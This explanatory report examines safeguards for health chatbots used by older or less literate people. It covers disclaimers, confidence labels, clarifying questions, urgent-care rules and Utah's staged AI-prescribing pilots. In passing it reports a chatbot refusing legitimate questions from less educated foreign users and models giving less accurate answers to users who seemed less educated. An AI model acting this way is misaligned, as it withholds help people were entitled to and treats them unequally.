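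People who read slowly may be most at risk of being misled, since a familiar, reassuring word takes less effort to read than the note beneath it. Another reason for concern is that people tend to trust answers with fabricated references, according to Ryser and colleagues' review of earlier experiments. In this trial, perceived trustworthiness fell slightly, so the labels and the reminder together did not make the answers look more authoritative. But the labels might have raised trust while the reminder lowered it by more. Researchers would need to test each one separately, and include some wrong answers, to find out.

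### Explaining how chatbots go wrong

Zhou and colleagues tested whether explaining the risks of chatbots helps people more than a disclaimer does. They recruited 500 American adults through Prolific. Of these, 116 saw only the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read cards that each described one risk, gave an example of a bad health conversation and explained what was wrong with it. Some read about chatbots' risks in general and others about health risks. Some people in each group also read about the causes, such as the way a language model picks words by probability. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

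Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the disclaimer group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones, and explaining the causes made no clear difference. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions, but they did not make people less inclined to prefer a chatbot for company when they felt lonely.

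However, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their written comments, many participants said they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Another thought the bad examples didn't apply to someone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT.

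The effects depended on how much people knew about AI. In the disclaimer group, those who knew least had the most trust and were the most confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The cards also lowered trust most among those who knew least. Only people who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards than without them.

Zhou and colleagues measured AI knowledge with two questions, so one mistake shifted a person's score by half the scale. They also report ten tests of whether a personal trait changed the cards' effects. If no trait changed the effects and the tests were independent, there would be about a 29% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for AI knowledge and trust (p = 0.033). The result for confidence is much stronger (p = 0.001).

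Zhou and colleagues regard the drop in trust from 3.13 to 2.73 as a correction, especially for people who knew little about AI. That is plausible, but they did not measure how reliable the chatbot's answers were, so the study does not show whether 3.13 was too high.

The experiment is also a weak guide to how older people or people with low literacy would respond. Only 24 participants were 65 or over, and 55% had at least a bachelor's degree. The cards took their wording from two academic lists of risks, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may be hard for people without a technical background. A more useful card for the father with the feverish son might have one spoken sentence, "Ring this nurse before you give a child any medicine," and a phone number.

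### What "85% confident" means

Disclaimers and risk cards apply to all of a chatbot's answers. But a statement of confidence can vary between answers, so it could in principle help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer, about caring for a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Under the answer, most people saw an indicator of high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. Others saw only source icons, or nothing.

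People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and wrong answers at 3.62. They also rated answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62. The researchers had assigned the indicators at random, so an arbitrary label affected people's judgement about as much as the truth did, and its effect was much the same on right and wrong answers.

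The two effects seem to add together, which gives a rough idea of what better labels could achieve. If a chatbot's labels always matched the truth, the gap between right and wrong answers would still be small, about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and it would vanish if the labels were always wrong. A company would therefore need good evidence that its chatbot's confidence tracks its accuracy before displaying that confidence.

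Users may also disagree about what an AI's stated confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users, all under 30. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the program had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". The same percentage could therefore lead one user to call a pharmacist and another not to. If young people who use AI every week disagree this much, someone who has trouble reading an ice-cream nutrition label is unlikely to find percentages easier to interpret.

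Plain words such as "I'm not sure about this" are easier to follow, especially when spoken aloud. But of the wrong answers in Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants most often accepted the two that were worded tentatively. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject right answers.

### Links that few people open

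Source links let a user check a particular claim, and people say they want them. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Their most common ways of checking an answer included looking things up online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Only 39 said they never checked, and only 14 said they always did.

Logged behaviour suggests that users seldom check references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and logged their use of the references. Even with ChatGPT, whose references they used most, the students hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. They were still satisfied with most of the answers, including those from a chatbot with rather inaccurate references. The questions covered subjects such as science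 and sport, so older people with a worrying symptom might behave differently. But these students seldom checked the references even though they were used to screens, could read well and had been asked to judge accuracy.

A user who opens a link has to work out whether the page supports the answer. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those search engines are long out of date, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. Users still have to make the same check, though, because even a page from a respected hospital may be about a different kind of patient.

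People who check sources seem to benefit. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which those who did got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained. The experiment also suggested that providing sources made answers seem more credible. A link may therefore help a retired nurse who opens it and reads the guideline, but make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who doesn't open it.

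The health pages that adults in the Pittsburgh reading programme found were well above their reading level. A chatbot could make checking easier by showing the sentence it relied on and offering to read it aloud. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred designs that showed such excerpts. The user would still have to notice if the excerpt and the answer disagreed, but would no longer have to search a long page.

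### Making people wait

*Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots to create and resist disinformation, suggests making users wait to encourage analytical thinking, but it did not test this.

A pause might help someone who reads slowly to reach a warning late in the answer before acting on the beginning. A newcomer might think the program had frozen. A pause also gives people time but not the medical knowledge to judge the answer. Warren and colleagues made everyone study the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, and participants still rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones. This suggests that half a minute of looking isn't enough, although the study didn't test the effect of a pause, since nobody was allowed to answer sooner.

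A pause is more promising if it gives the user something to do. Before showing advice to change a dose, a chatbot could ask the user to pick up the packet and read out the name and strength of the tablets. This would take about as long as a countdown and might reveal a mistake.

### Teaching people which questions to ask

A lesson can prepare people before they have a symptom to worry about. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested two short lessons on Australians who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. Six members of the public helped develop the lessons. One was an animation of 3 minutes 40 seconds with a voiceover and captions, and the other was a set of seven images with text. A control group saw a government poster about healthy eating.

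The 592 people in the analysis then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT lower-risk and higher-risk questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Lower-risk questions were about general knowledge, such as "What is gout?", while higher-risk ones needed a clinician's judgement, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

| | Control | Images | Animation |
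|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| Would ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 3.14 | 3.7 | 4.13 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 3.17 | 2.84 | 2.58 |

Trust fell, as it did with the risk cards, but people remained just as willing to ask the lower-risk questions. They had learned to distinguish between kinds of question, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The animation worked better than the images and required less reading.

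The lessons' effect on higher-risk questions did not detectably vary with health literacy or age. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because only 103 participants across the three groups had limited or marginal health literacy, and the age comparison was between people under 45 and everyone older. In all three groups, participants with low health literacy were less willing to ask the lower-risk questions. These include asking ChatGPT to simplify reliable information, which could be especially useful to them. Some of these people might benefit more from a lesson on what a chatbot is good for than from another warning.

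Ayre and colleagues measured intentions minutes after the lesson, and participants had to stay on the page until the animation finished, which someone scrolling through social media would not have to do. A person who learns not to ask ChatGPT whether to see a doctor may ring a clinic instead, or may do nothing.

Longer courses for older adults have measured skill as well as intentions, but with websites rather than chatbots. *Individualistic Versus Collaborative Learning in an eHealth Literacy Intervention for Older Adults* (Vazquez, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes teaching 466 Americans aged 60 to 96 in libraries, senior centres and similar places. About 42% had never used the Internet. Participants came twice a week for four weeks and had six two-hour lessons and two test sessions. They learned to use a computer, find information on MedlinePlus (a US government health site) and judge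 the quality of other sites.

In the tests, participants had to say whether each of eight health websites was reliable. Their average score rose from 4.02 before the course to 5.04 after it, and was 5.24 six months later. Tossing a coin for each site would give an average of 4, so participants started at about chance level, although "can't decide" counted as a wrong answer.

Participants' self-ratings rose much more than their skill at judging websites. Their average score on eHEALS, a self-rating scale that runs from 8 to 40, rose from 19.86 to 33.37. This was a gain of about 1.7 pre-course standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for skill. By the end, participants felt very capable but were still wrong or undecided about roughly three sites in eight. If confident people accept answers more readily, such a course could increase overreliance on a chatbot even as it improves judgement.

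Everyone in the study took the course, either alone or in small groups, so some of the improvement may come from taking the same kind of test twice. Only 41% returned after six months, and those who did had more computer experience at the start. The six-month result is still notable because participants judged websites as well as before even though their computer skills had declined.

Much of the other evidence for such courses relies on self-ratings. *Effectiveness of Digital Health Literacy Interventions in Older Adults* pooled seven studies and used eHEALS, a self-rating scale, as its main measure, so it probably overstates how much people's skills improved. *An integrative systematic review on interventions to improve layperson’s ability* found that training in navigating and evaluating websites was effective, mainly among older adults. About a third of its 12 studies measured participants'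 health, and only one course clearly improved it.

Research on digital health literacy training has mostly left out adults who struggle to read and write. *Digital Health Literacy in Adults With Low Reading and Writing Skills*, a German study, notes that two earlier reviews of such training covered older adults and people with various illnesses but not this group. It recommends practical exercises and a mix of in-person teaching and online material such as videos.

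### Right answers lost to caution

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose Ruth gets 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a warning lowers the share she accepts from 95% to 80%. If she still can't tell which answers are right, she accepts 64 right answers instead of 76, and 16 wrong ones instead of 19. She avoids three wrong answers but loses 12 right ones. The warning is worth it only if accepting a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That may well be true of reassurance about chest pain, but probably not of advice about dry skin.

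If the warning left Omar, who has better judgement, with no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers, he would lose only about three right answers for each wrong one he avoided. General warnings are therefore least efficient for the people who most need protection, and they become less efficient as chatbots improve. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, the same warning would make Ruth reject 19 right answers for every wrong one she avoided.

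The experiments largely support this objection. The low-confidence labels lowered people's ratings of both right and wrong answers, and the safeguards in the 400-person trial generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

A person who doubts an answer doesn't have to reject it. If Ruth took the 15 answers she now doubts to a pharmacist, she could keep the 12 right ones and drop the three wrong ones, but that would take 15 conversations. The Chinese trial offers some support for this, because participants' intention to verify rose while their intention to rely did not clearly fall. However, nobody in that trial had to phone anyone, and most didn't open the panel.

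People can learn to doubt some kinds of answer and not others. The Australian lessons had this effect on people's intentions, at least in the short term, and they reached people without degrees. A warning that appeared only with advice about doses or urgent symptoms might work similarly, and because people would see it less often, they might be less likely to stop noticing it.

Both replies assume the user can ask someone else. In KFF's poll, few older users cited lack of access to a doctor as a major reason for asking AI about their health, but many low-income users cited cost. Advice to "ask a professional" is therefore more practical for many older people than for poor people of any age, who may be using a chatbot because they can't afford a professional.

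## Safeguards that work without the user's checking

A safeguard suits people who cannot verify answers if it would protect even someone who believes everything a chatbot tells them. Ruth comes close to this, because she accepts 95% of answers whether they are right or wrong. If 20 of her 100 answers are wrong, she accepts 19 of them. A warning helps only if it changes how she reads. If the chatbot's developers stopped half of the wrong answers from reaching her, she would accept nine or ten without doing anything differently.

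To work without the user's checking, a safeguard has to change what the chatbot tells people or have someone step in before the answer causes harm. Warnings, source links, lessons and even clear explanations do neither. Mathur and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which people understood an AI system better when it gave explanations in conversation, but also relied on it too much.

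Most of the measures that developers can build into a chatbot still need something from the user.

| Measure | What the user still has to do | Tests with older or less literate people |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing facts | Answer the questions | Very few took part in the main study |
| Urgent-care advice when danger signs appear | Mention the sign, then go | Mostly tests on written cases, without users |
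| Handing over to a person | Accept the handover | In use in Utah, with no results by age or literacy |
| Answering only from vetted sources | Describe the problem well enough to find the right page | Little direct evidence |
| Plain language | Follow the advice | Common for leaflets and labels, rare for chatbots |
| Teach-back | Restate the advice | In clinics, with patients who have low health literacy |

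### Asking before answering

The 78-year-old woman who asks about ibuprofen for her knee has an 80% chance of mentioning each of her blood thinner, kidney disease and water tablet, but only about an even chance of mentioning all three. If the chatbot asked about each one and that raised each chance to 95%, her chance of mentioning all three would rise to 86%, and she wouldn't need to know why the questions mattered.

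*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies of this approach with 163 American adults, who asked about their own health. The first three were interview studies with 33 people. In one, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. In the next, the chatbot put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and another took them as "just questions for me to ask myself". The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation.

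In the fourth study, 130 people used both this version and an ordinary chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for at least three minutes each. The order was random and they didn't know which was which. The new version's first reply contained a clarifying question in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary chatbot. When people asked what was causing a symptom, they also talked to the new version for longer, averaging 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. They rated it as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future.

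Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction but not accuracy. A 25-year-old man said the questions made him "a little more confident" in the chatbot. If questions raise trust without improving the answers, they make things worse for someone like Ruth. The study also provides little evidence about the people who most need help, since only eight of the 130 participants said they were over 60 and only one had not finished high school. A 75-year-old woman in the third study preferred the ordinary single column because it was "less confusing", so the layout that helps some people notice the questions may put others off.

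A sample conversation shows both the benefit and the remaining risk. A 40-year-old man asked only for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. In answer to the chatbot's questions, he said that he had had a count of 642,000, well above normal, that he took a drug called hydroxyurea, and that his specialist had recorded a count of 425,000. These facts allowed the chatbot to discuss his condition instead of reciting a range. But it put the two counts in the wrong order and told him that his platelets seemed to be rising despite the drug. He corrected the mistake, but a user who accepted the chatbot's answer might have concluded that the treatment was failing.

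Adding an instruction to ask more questions may not give developers the same benefit. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which this instruction made models perform worse, and they specially trained their own version. They also cite evidence that people find it hard to answer two questions combined into one. Short questions, read aloud one at a time, would probably work best for the 35-year-old father who reads with difficulty. But each extra question takes time, and he may give up if he has to answer ten while his son has a fever.

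### Urgent care as the default

Developers can set a rule that when a message mentions a danger sign, such as chest pain, a sudden severe headache or weakness on one side of the body, the chatbot first tells the user to call an ambulance and explains afterwards. A separate program that reads every message could apply this rule throughout a long conversation, so the warning would not fade as ChatGPT's reminders to Winters allegedly did. But the program might still have missed his blood clots unless it connected his dizziness and tender groin with his weeks in a recliner.

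A rule for obvious signs of an emergency may add little to what recent models already do, since ChatGPT Health caught the strokes and severe allergic reactions in its triage test. A useful rule would have to cover emergencies that develop gradually, which are harder to detect with a list of words.

Rules that send users to hospital when they describe a worrying symptom also cause false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people describe such a symptom and 20 of them have an emergency. A strict rule catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly alarms 5% of the others, so it sends 67 people to hospital. A broader rule catches 19 but wrongly alarms 20% of the others, so it sends 215. The broader rule catches one more emergency but causes 147 more needless visits. Those visits delay care for other patients, and in the United States they can leave people with a large bill. Someone who has paid for one false alarm may stay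 at home the next time.

The objection that cautious chatbots burden patients and clinics is strong if every alarm leads to a hospital visit, but weaker if the chatbot refers less clear-cut cases to a nurse by telephone. Suppose all 215 people rang a nurse first, and the nurse correctly reassured three-quarters of the false alarms without missing an emergency. Then 68 people would go to hospital, almost the same number as under the strict rule, including the extra emergency. However, someone would have to pay for the 215 calls, and real nurses miss some emergencies. The chatbot should still send people with the clearest signs, such as a drooping face, straight to an ambulance.

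### Limits, handovers and vetted sources

A chatbot can also decline to answer questions outside the range its developers have tested. For someone who believes everything it says, a refusal is better than a wrong answer, but it helps only if someone else answers the question. Refusals like those Claude gave less educated foreign users in the 2024 experiment don't protect users who then guess or ask a worse source.

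Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is an example of a proper handover. The state lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The system looks for warning signs, drug interactions and other reasons not to renew, and passes problems to a clinician, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. For *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), an Axios reporter tried to renew a prescription that would normally qualify. The system refused and transferred the reporter to a doctor by video. The reporter had recently refilled the prescription and declined another, so the handover didn't depend on the patient spotting a mistake.

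Setting limits is easier for a program that only renews prescriptions than for one that answers questions about anything. A general chatbot's developers could still measure its accuracy by topic and have it refer questions on the weak topics, such as children's doses or stopping a heart drug, to a pharmacist or doctor. The imaginary user described earlier did this herself when she took every question about doses to a pharmacist. Automatic referral would fail whenever the chatbot misjudged the topic, and limits set too tightly would deny people answers that are usually right.

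Developers can also restrict a chatbot to answering from a library that clinicians have approved. Unlike links to sources, this protects people who never open them. The program can still misread a page or apply correct advice to the wrong patient. For example, accurate advice on treating knee pain may be dangerous for a woman with kidney disease. Printing the approved text word for word would prevent misquotation, but it would also lose much of what makes a chatbot useful to people who struggle to read. If the library contains nothing on a question, the program has to hand the question over to a person instead of answering from its general training.

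Searching the open web is a weaker measure. In the Oxford experiment, participants did poorly even with the chatbot that searched the web.

### Plain language and teach-back

Plain language protects people from misunderstanding correct advice. Most low scorers in the 2006 label experiment could not work out a day's dose from "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". A chatbot could instead write "Take 2 in the morning and 2 at night. That makes 4 a day." Writing this way takes almost no extra effort, although a careless simplification can leave out a warning.

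Plain language makes both right and wrong advice easier to follow. It may also make wrong advice more convincing, since participants in the GPT-3 experiment found even its less accurate answers easier to understand than doctors' answers, and trusted them more. Suppose a man gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and understands and follows half of each. If plain language raises that share to 90%, he follows 72 right answers instead of 40, and 18 wrong ones instead of 10. Plain language then does more good than harm as long as following a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as following a right one does good. That tradeoff is acceptable for advice about dry skin, but a chatbot should be accurate before it is made readable if it reassures people about chest pain.

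In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain the advice in their own words and corrects any misunderstanding. In 2003 Dean Schillinger and colleagues published a study of recorded visits by 74 patients with diabetes and low health literacy. Doctors checked patients' memory or understanding of only 12% of the new ideas they raised, but patients whose doctors checked tended to have better control of their blood sugar. This was not an experiment, so the doctors who checked may also have been better in other ways.

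A chatbot could use teach-back by asking, "How many will you take tonight?" If the user gives the wrong number, it can correct him before he takes them. Saying the plan aloud may also reveal that it is too long for someone with weak working memory to remember. But the chatbot checks the user's answer against its own advice. If that advice is wrong, it will praise him for repeating it accurately, and repetition tends to make false claims more believable. Teach-back therefore protects against misunderstood advice but not against wrong advice. Some people will also find it insulting, so it is better kept for doses and urgent instructions than used for every question.

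### Nurses, pharmacists, librarians and relatives

A person outside the conversation can catch an error that the chatbot and its user have both missed. Pharmacists are well placed to do this because they often know what else a customer takes. In Utah's renewal trial, pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and can refer any of them to a doctor, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits. This check can work even when the patient has no doubts about the renewal. But pharmacists see only the advice that brings someone to the pharmacy. They won't know if a chatbot tells a man to stop his tablets, double a dose he has at home or stay in his recliner.

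A nurse line covers more of these cases, if people call it. A button that places the call would help someone who has trouble finding the number. The chatbot could also send the nurse a summary so the caller wouldn't have to explain everything again. The nurse should still ask her own questions, because a summary that wrongly attributes the symptoms to a pulled muscle could mislead her too.

Librarians can sit beside someone, help them word a question and find a health service's page. They reach older people who have never used a computer, as the American library courses did. They are not trained to judge whether a dose is right for a particular person, so they help mainly by directing people to a better source or to a clinician.

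Relatives already do much of this work. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* describes a British survey in which five carers answered for people with cognitive impairment. A daughter who knows her father's illnesses may notice that an answer ignores one of them. But she may be no better than he is at judging medical advice, and she can't mention that he has been skipping tablets if he hasn't told her.

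Older users also lose privacy when relatives can read their conversations. A woman may not ask about incontinence or low mood if her son can see what she writes. A shared account creates a medical risk as well, because a chatbot with a memory could answer the son as if he had his mother's kidney disease. The safest arrangement is probably to let the older person choose what to share each time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a similar rule for an acne-treatment company, which may send a patient's data to someone the patient names only with explicit consent or on the patient's instruction.

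Help can also turn into dependence. Choudhry, Mshvelidze and colleagues (2026), in *Motivations, Barriers, and the Potential of AI in Physical Activity Apps*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 65 and over about health technology. Their main aim was to stay independent, and they worried about their privacy and about losing their independence to AI. All 20 had degrees, so people who read poorly may feel differently. For example, a father who has always handed his phone to his daughter might be happy to keep doing so, but he would have nobody to ask when she is away.

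### A review that loosens in stages

Clinician review is the most direct way to protect users who accept everything the AI tells them, but it is also one of the most expensive. Utah is testing how much a company can reduce that review. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) gives the company's account of three stages.

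| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review | Protection for a patient who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Strong |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reads every case afterwards, at least weekly | Partial, since the patient may already have started treatment |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reads a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Weak for any one patient |

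ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the later reviews as more frequent, with daily checks in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. A patient with a bad prescription might use it for a day or a week before a doctor sees the case.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These targets are less demanding than they sound. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. With no events in 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. This may be enough evidence for an acne cream, which is unlikely to cause serious harm, but not for a blood thinner. Nolla reported before the pilot that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations,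 so by its own count it had already met the agreement target.

Doctors' agreement with an AI may overstate its accuracy if they see its choice before making their own. They also have a legal reason to go along with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post on clinical AI, describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved in the case, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed.

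If the app issues four bad prescriptions in a month during the third stage, a random 10% sample has only a 34% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every side effect improves the odds only if the patient recognises and reports it, so this part of the safeguard still depends on the user.

Some of the pilot's protections stay the same throughout. The system can choose only from treatments the company has already approved, and patients can message a doctor at any time at no extra charge. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that people with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor. In the third stage, the short list of treatments probably protects someone who never questions a prescription more than the monthly sample does.

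The pilot will provide little evidence about older users, since acne mostly affects younger people. The earlier renewal trial is closer to their needs, but doctors there have been less willing to give up oversight. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the trial at once because nobody had consulted the board beforehand and patients might be at risk. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The trial continued, but Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November. Ten months into the trial, it had not reached the stages that would save clinicians the most time.

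On 24 November 2026 Utah published a draft law with a stricter standard. It would count a review as "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it, and could change or reject it. Reviewing only a sample, reviewing afterwards, or giving the reviewer too little time or information would not count. By this standard, the acne pilot has meaningful review only in its first stage. Systems without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. The draft had no bill number when Nonalgorithmic described it, and the state was still asking for comments.

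### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, so intent is not necessary. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

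A chatbot that exploited an old man's loneliness to sell him a useless supplement in place of his heart tablets could well break this rule. An unintended mistake about a dose probably would not, even if he was 85 and believed it, because the chatbot would not have exploited any vulnerability. The rule does not list low literacy. A lawyer might argue that it is part of a person's social situation, but that argument would be hard to make for a well-paid graduate who knows little about medicine. The ban also does not require a chatbot to ask for missing facts, recognise an emergency or hand the user over to a nurse.

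Tanner reports that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for AI in health care, and that 22 states enacted 33 laws on the subject in the first seven months of 2026. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how state rules differ on chatbot disclosures, mental health and software that writes up medical notes.

Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has barred chatbot developers and operators from using words or letters that imply that a licensed person is giving the advice. A chatbot cannot call itself "Dr" or offer a "nurse's assessment" if no nurse is involved. This gives users limited protection by removing a misleading cue without relying on them to notice it. Such cues can matter, since a photograph of a smiling doctor made both students and older people rely more on the diabetes app. However, the law may not cover a photograph without words,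 and a chatbot that complies can still give the wrong dose.

Medical device law could apply to the answers themselves, but it mostly doesn't cover general chatbots. In both the United States and the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Companies such as OpenAI describe their assistants as a source of information that doesn't replace a doctor. That description warns users, and it also helps keep the product from being regulated as a medical device. It is harder for the makers of an acne app, such as Nolla's, to argue that their product only provides information. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

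As a result, safeguards are applied unevenly. Nolla needed an agreement with the state and two doctors' signatures to recommend an acne cream to its first patients, while a general chatbot can tell someone with chest pain that it is probably indigestion without either.

Liability applies more broadly, though only after someone has been hurt. Utah's contract forbids Nolla to use its terms of use to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The draft law would go further and let patients sue companies for malpractice if they control systems that act before a clinician's review. Companies that might have to pay damages have a reason to build in the other safeguards. Liability gives less protection to people who don't realise that bad advice harmed them, and those who can't judge an answer may be the least likely to realise.

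### The same protection for everyone, or a different one for each

If older or less literate people face more risk, a company might switch on stronger safeguards only for them. Age would be the easiest trigger, but the OECD's figures suggest that it would miss most low-skilled adults. An 80-year-old retired nurse would also reasonably object if a chatbot refused to discuss her blood thinner because of her age.

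Such restrictions also risk driving older people away. *Exploring Information Access* notes that some technology for older adults is overly simple because its designers focus on the skills people have lost instead of those they have kept. Some of the people Choudhry and colleagues interviewed found game-like features in health apps condescending, though the features were meant to encourage them.

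Age still matters medically in judging symptoms, for example when an 85-year-old woman suddenly becomes confused, but guessing from her age how well she understands the answer is stereotyping.

Guessing literacy from someone's writing would be more precise than using age, but still not precise enough. Suppose a program correctly identifies 80% of people with low literacy and 80% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 people, 260 of whom have low literacy, it would flag 208 of them and miss 52. It would also flag 148 of the other 740, so about four in ten flags would be wrong. Dictation and spelling correction would make the guesses less accurate.

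Labeling a user as low-literacy could itself do harm. Models have already given less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated. An insurer or advertiser might also want to know who reads poorly. Utah's contract with Nolla bars the company from selling patients' data or information derived from it, but many chatbot users aren't covered by such a contract.

Many clinics avoid the problem by communicating with every patient as if they might have trouble understanding, an approach that AHRQ calls universal precautions. Chatbots could likewise give every user the measures that protect against serious harm: the question about other medicines, the opening instruction to call an ambulance and the way to reach a nurse. This would take good readers a little more time, but nobody would have to prove that they needed help.

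A universal default has to suit very different people. If developers set it for the most vulnerable, everyone else could get too many questions and referrals. It makes sense to keep the compulsory part short and to base it on how dangerous the question is, not on a guess about the person asking. Users can choose the rest, including how long the answers are, whether to hear them aloud and whether a relative sees them. The father might choose two spoken sentences and the nurse a full page with the guideline attached, but both would get the same first sentence if they asked about sudden chest pain.
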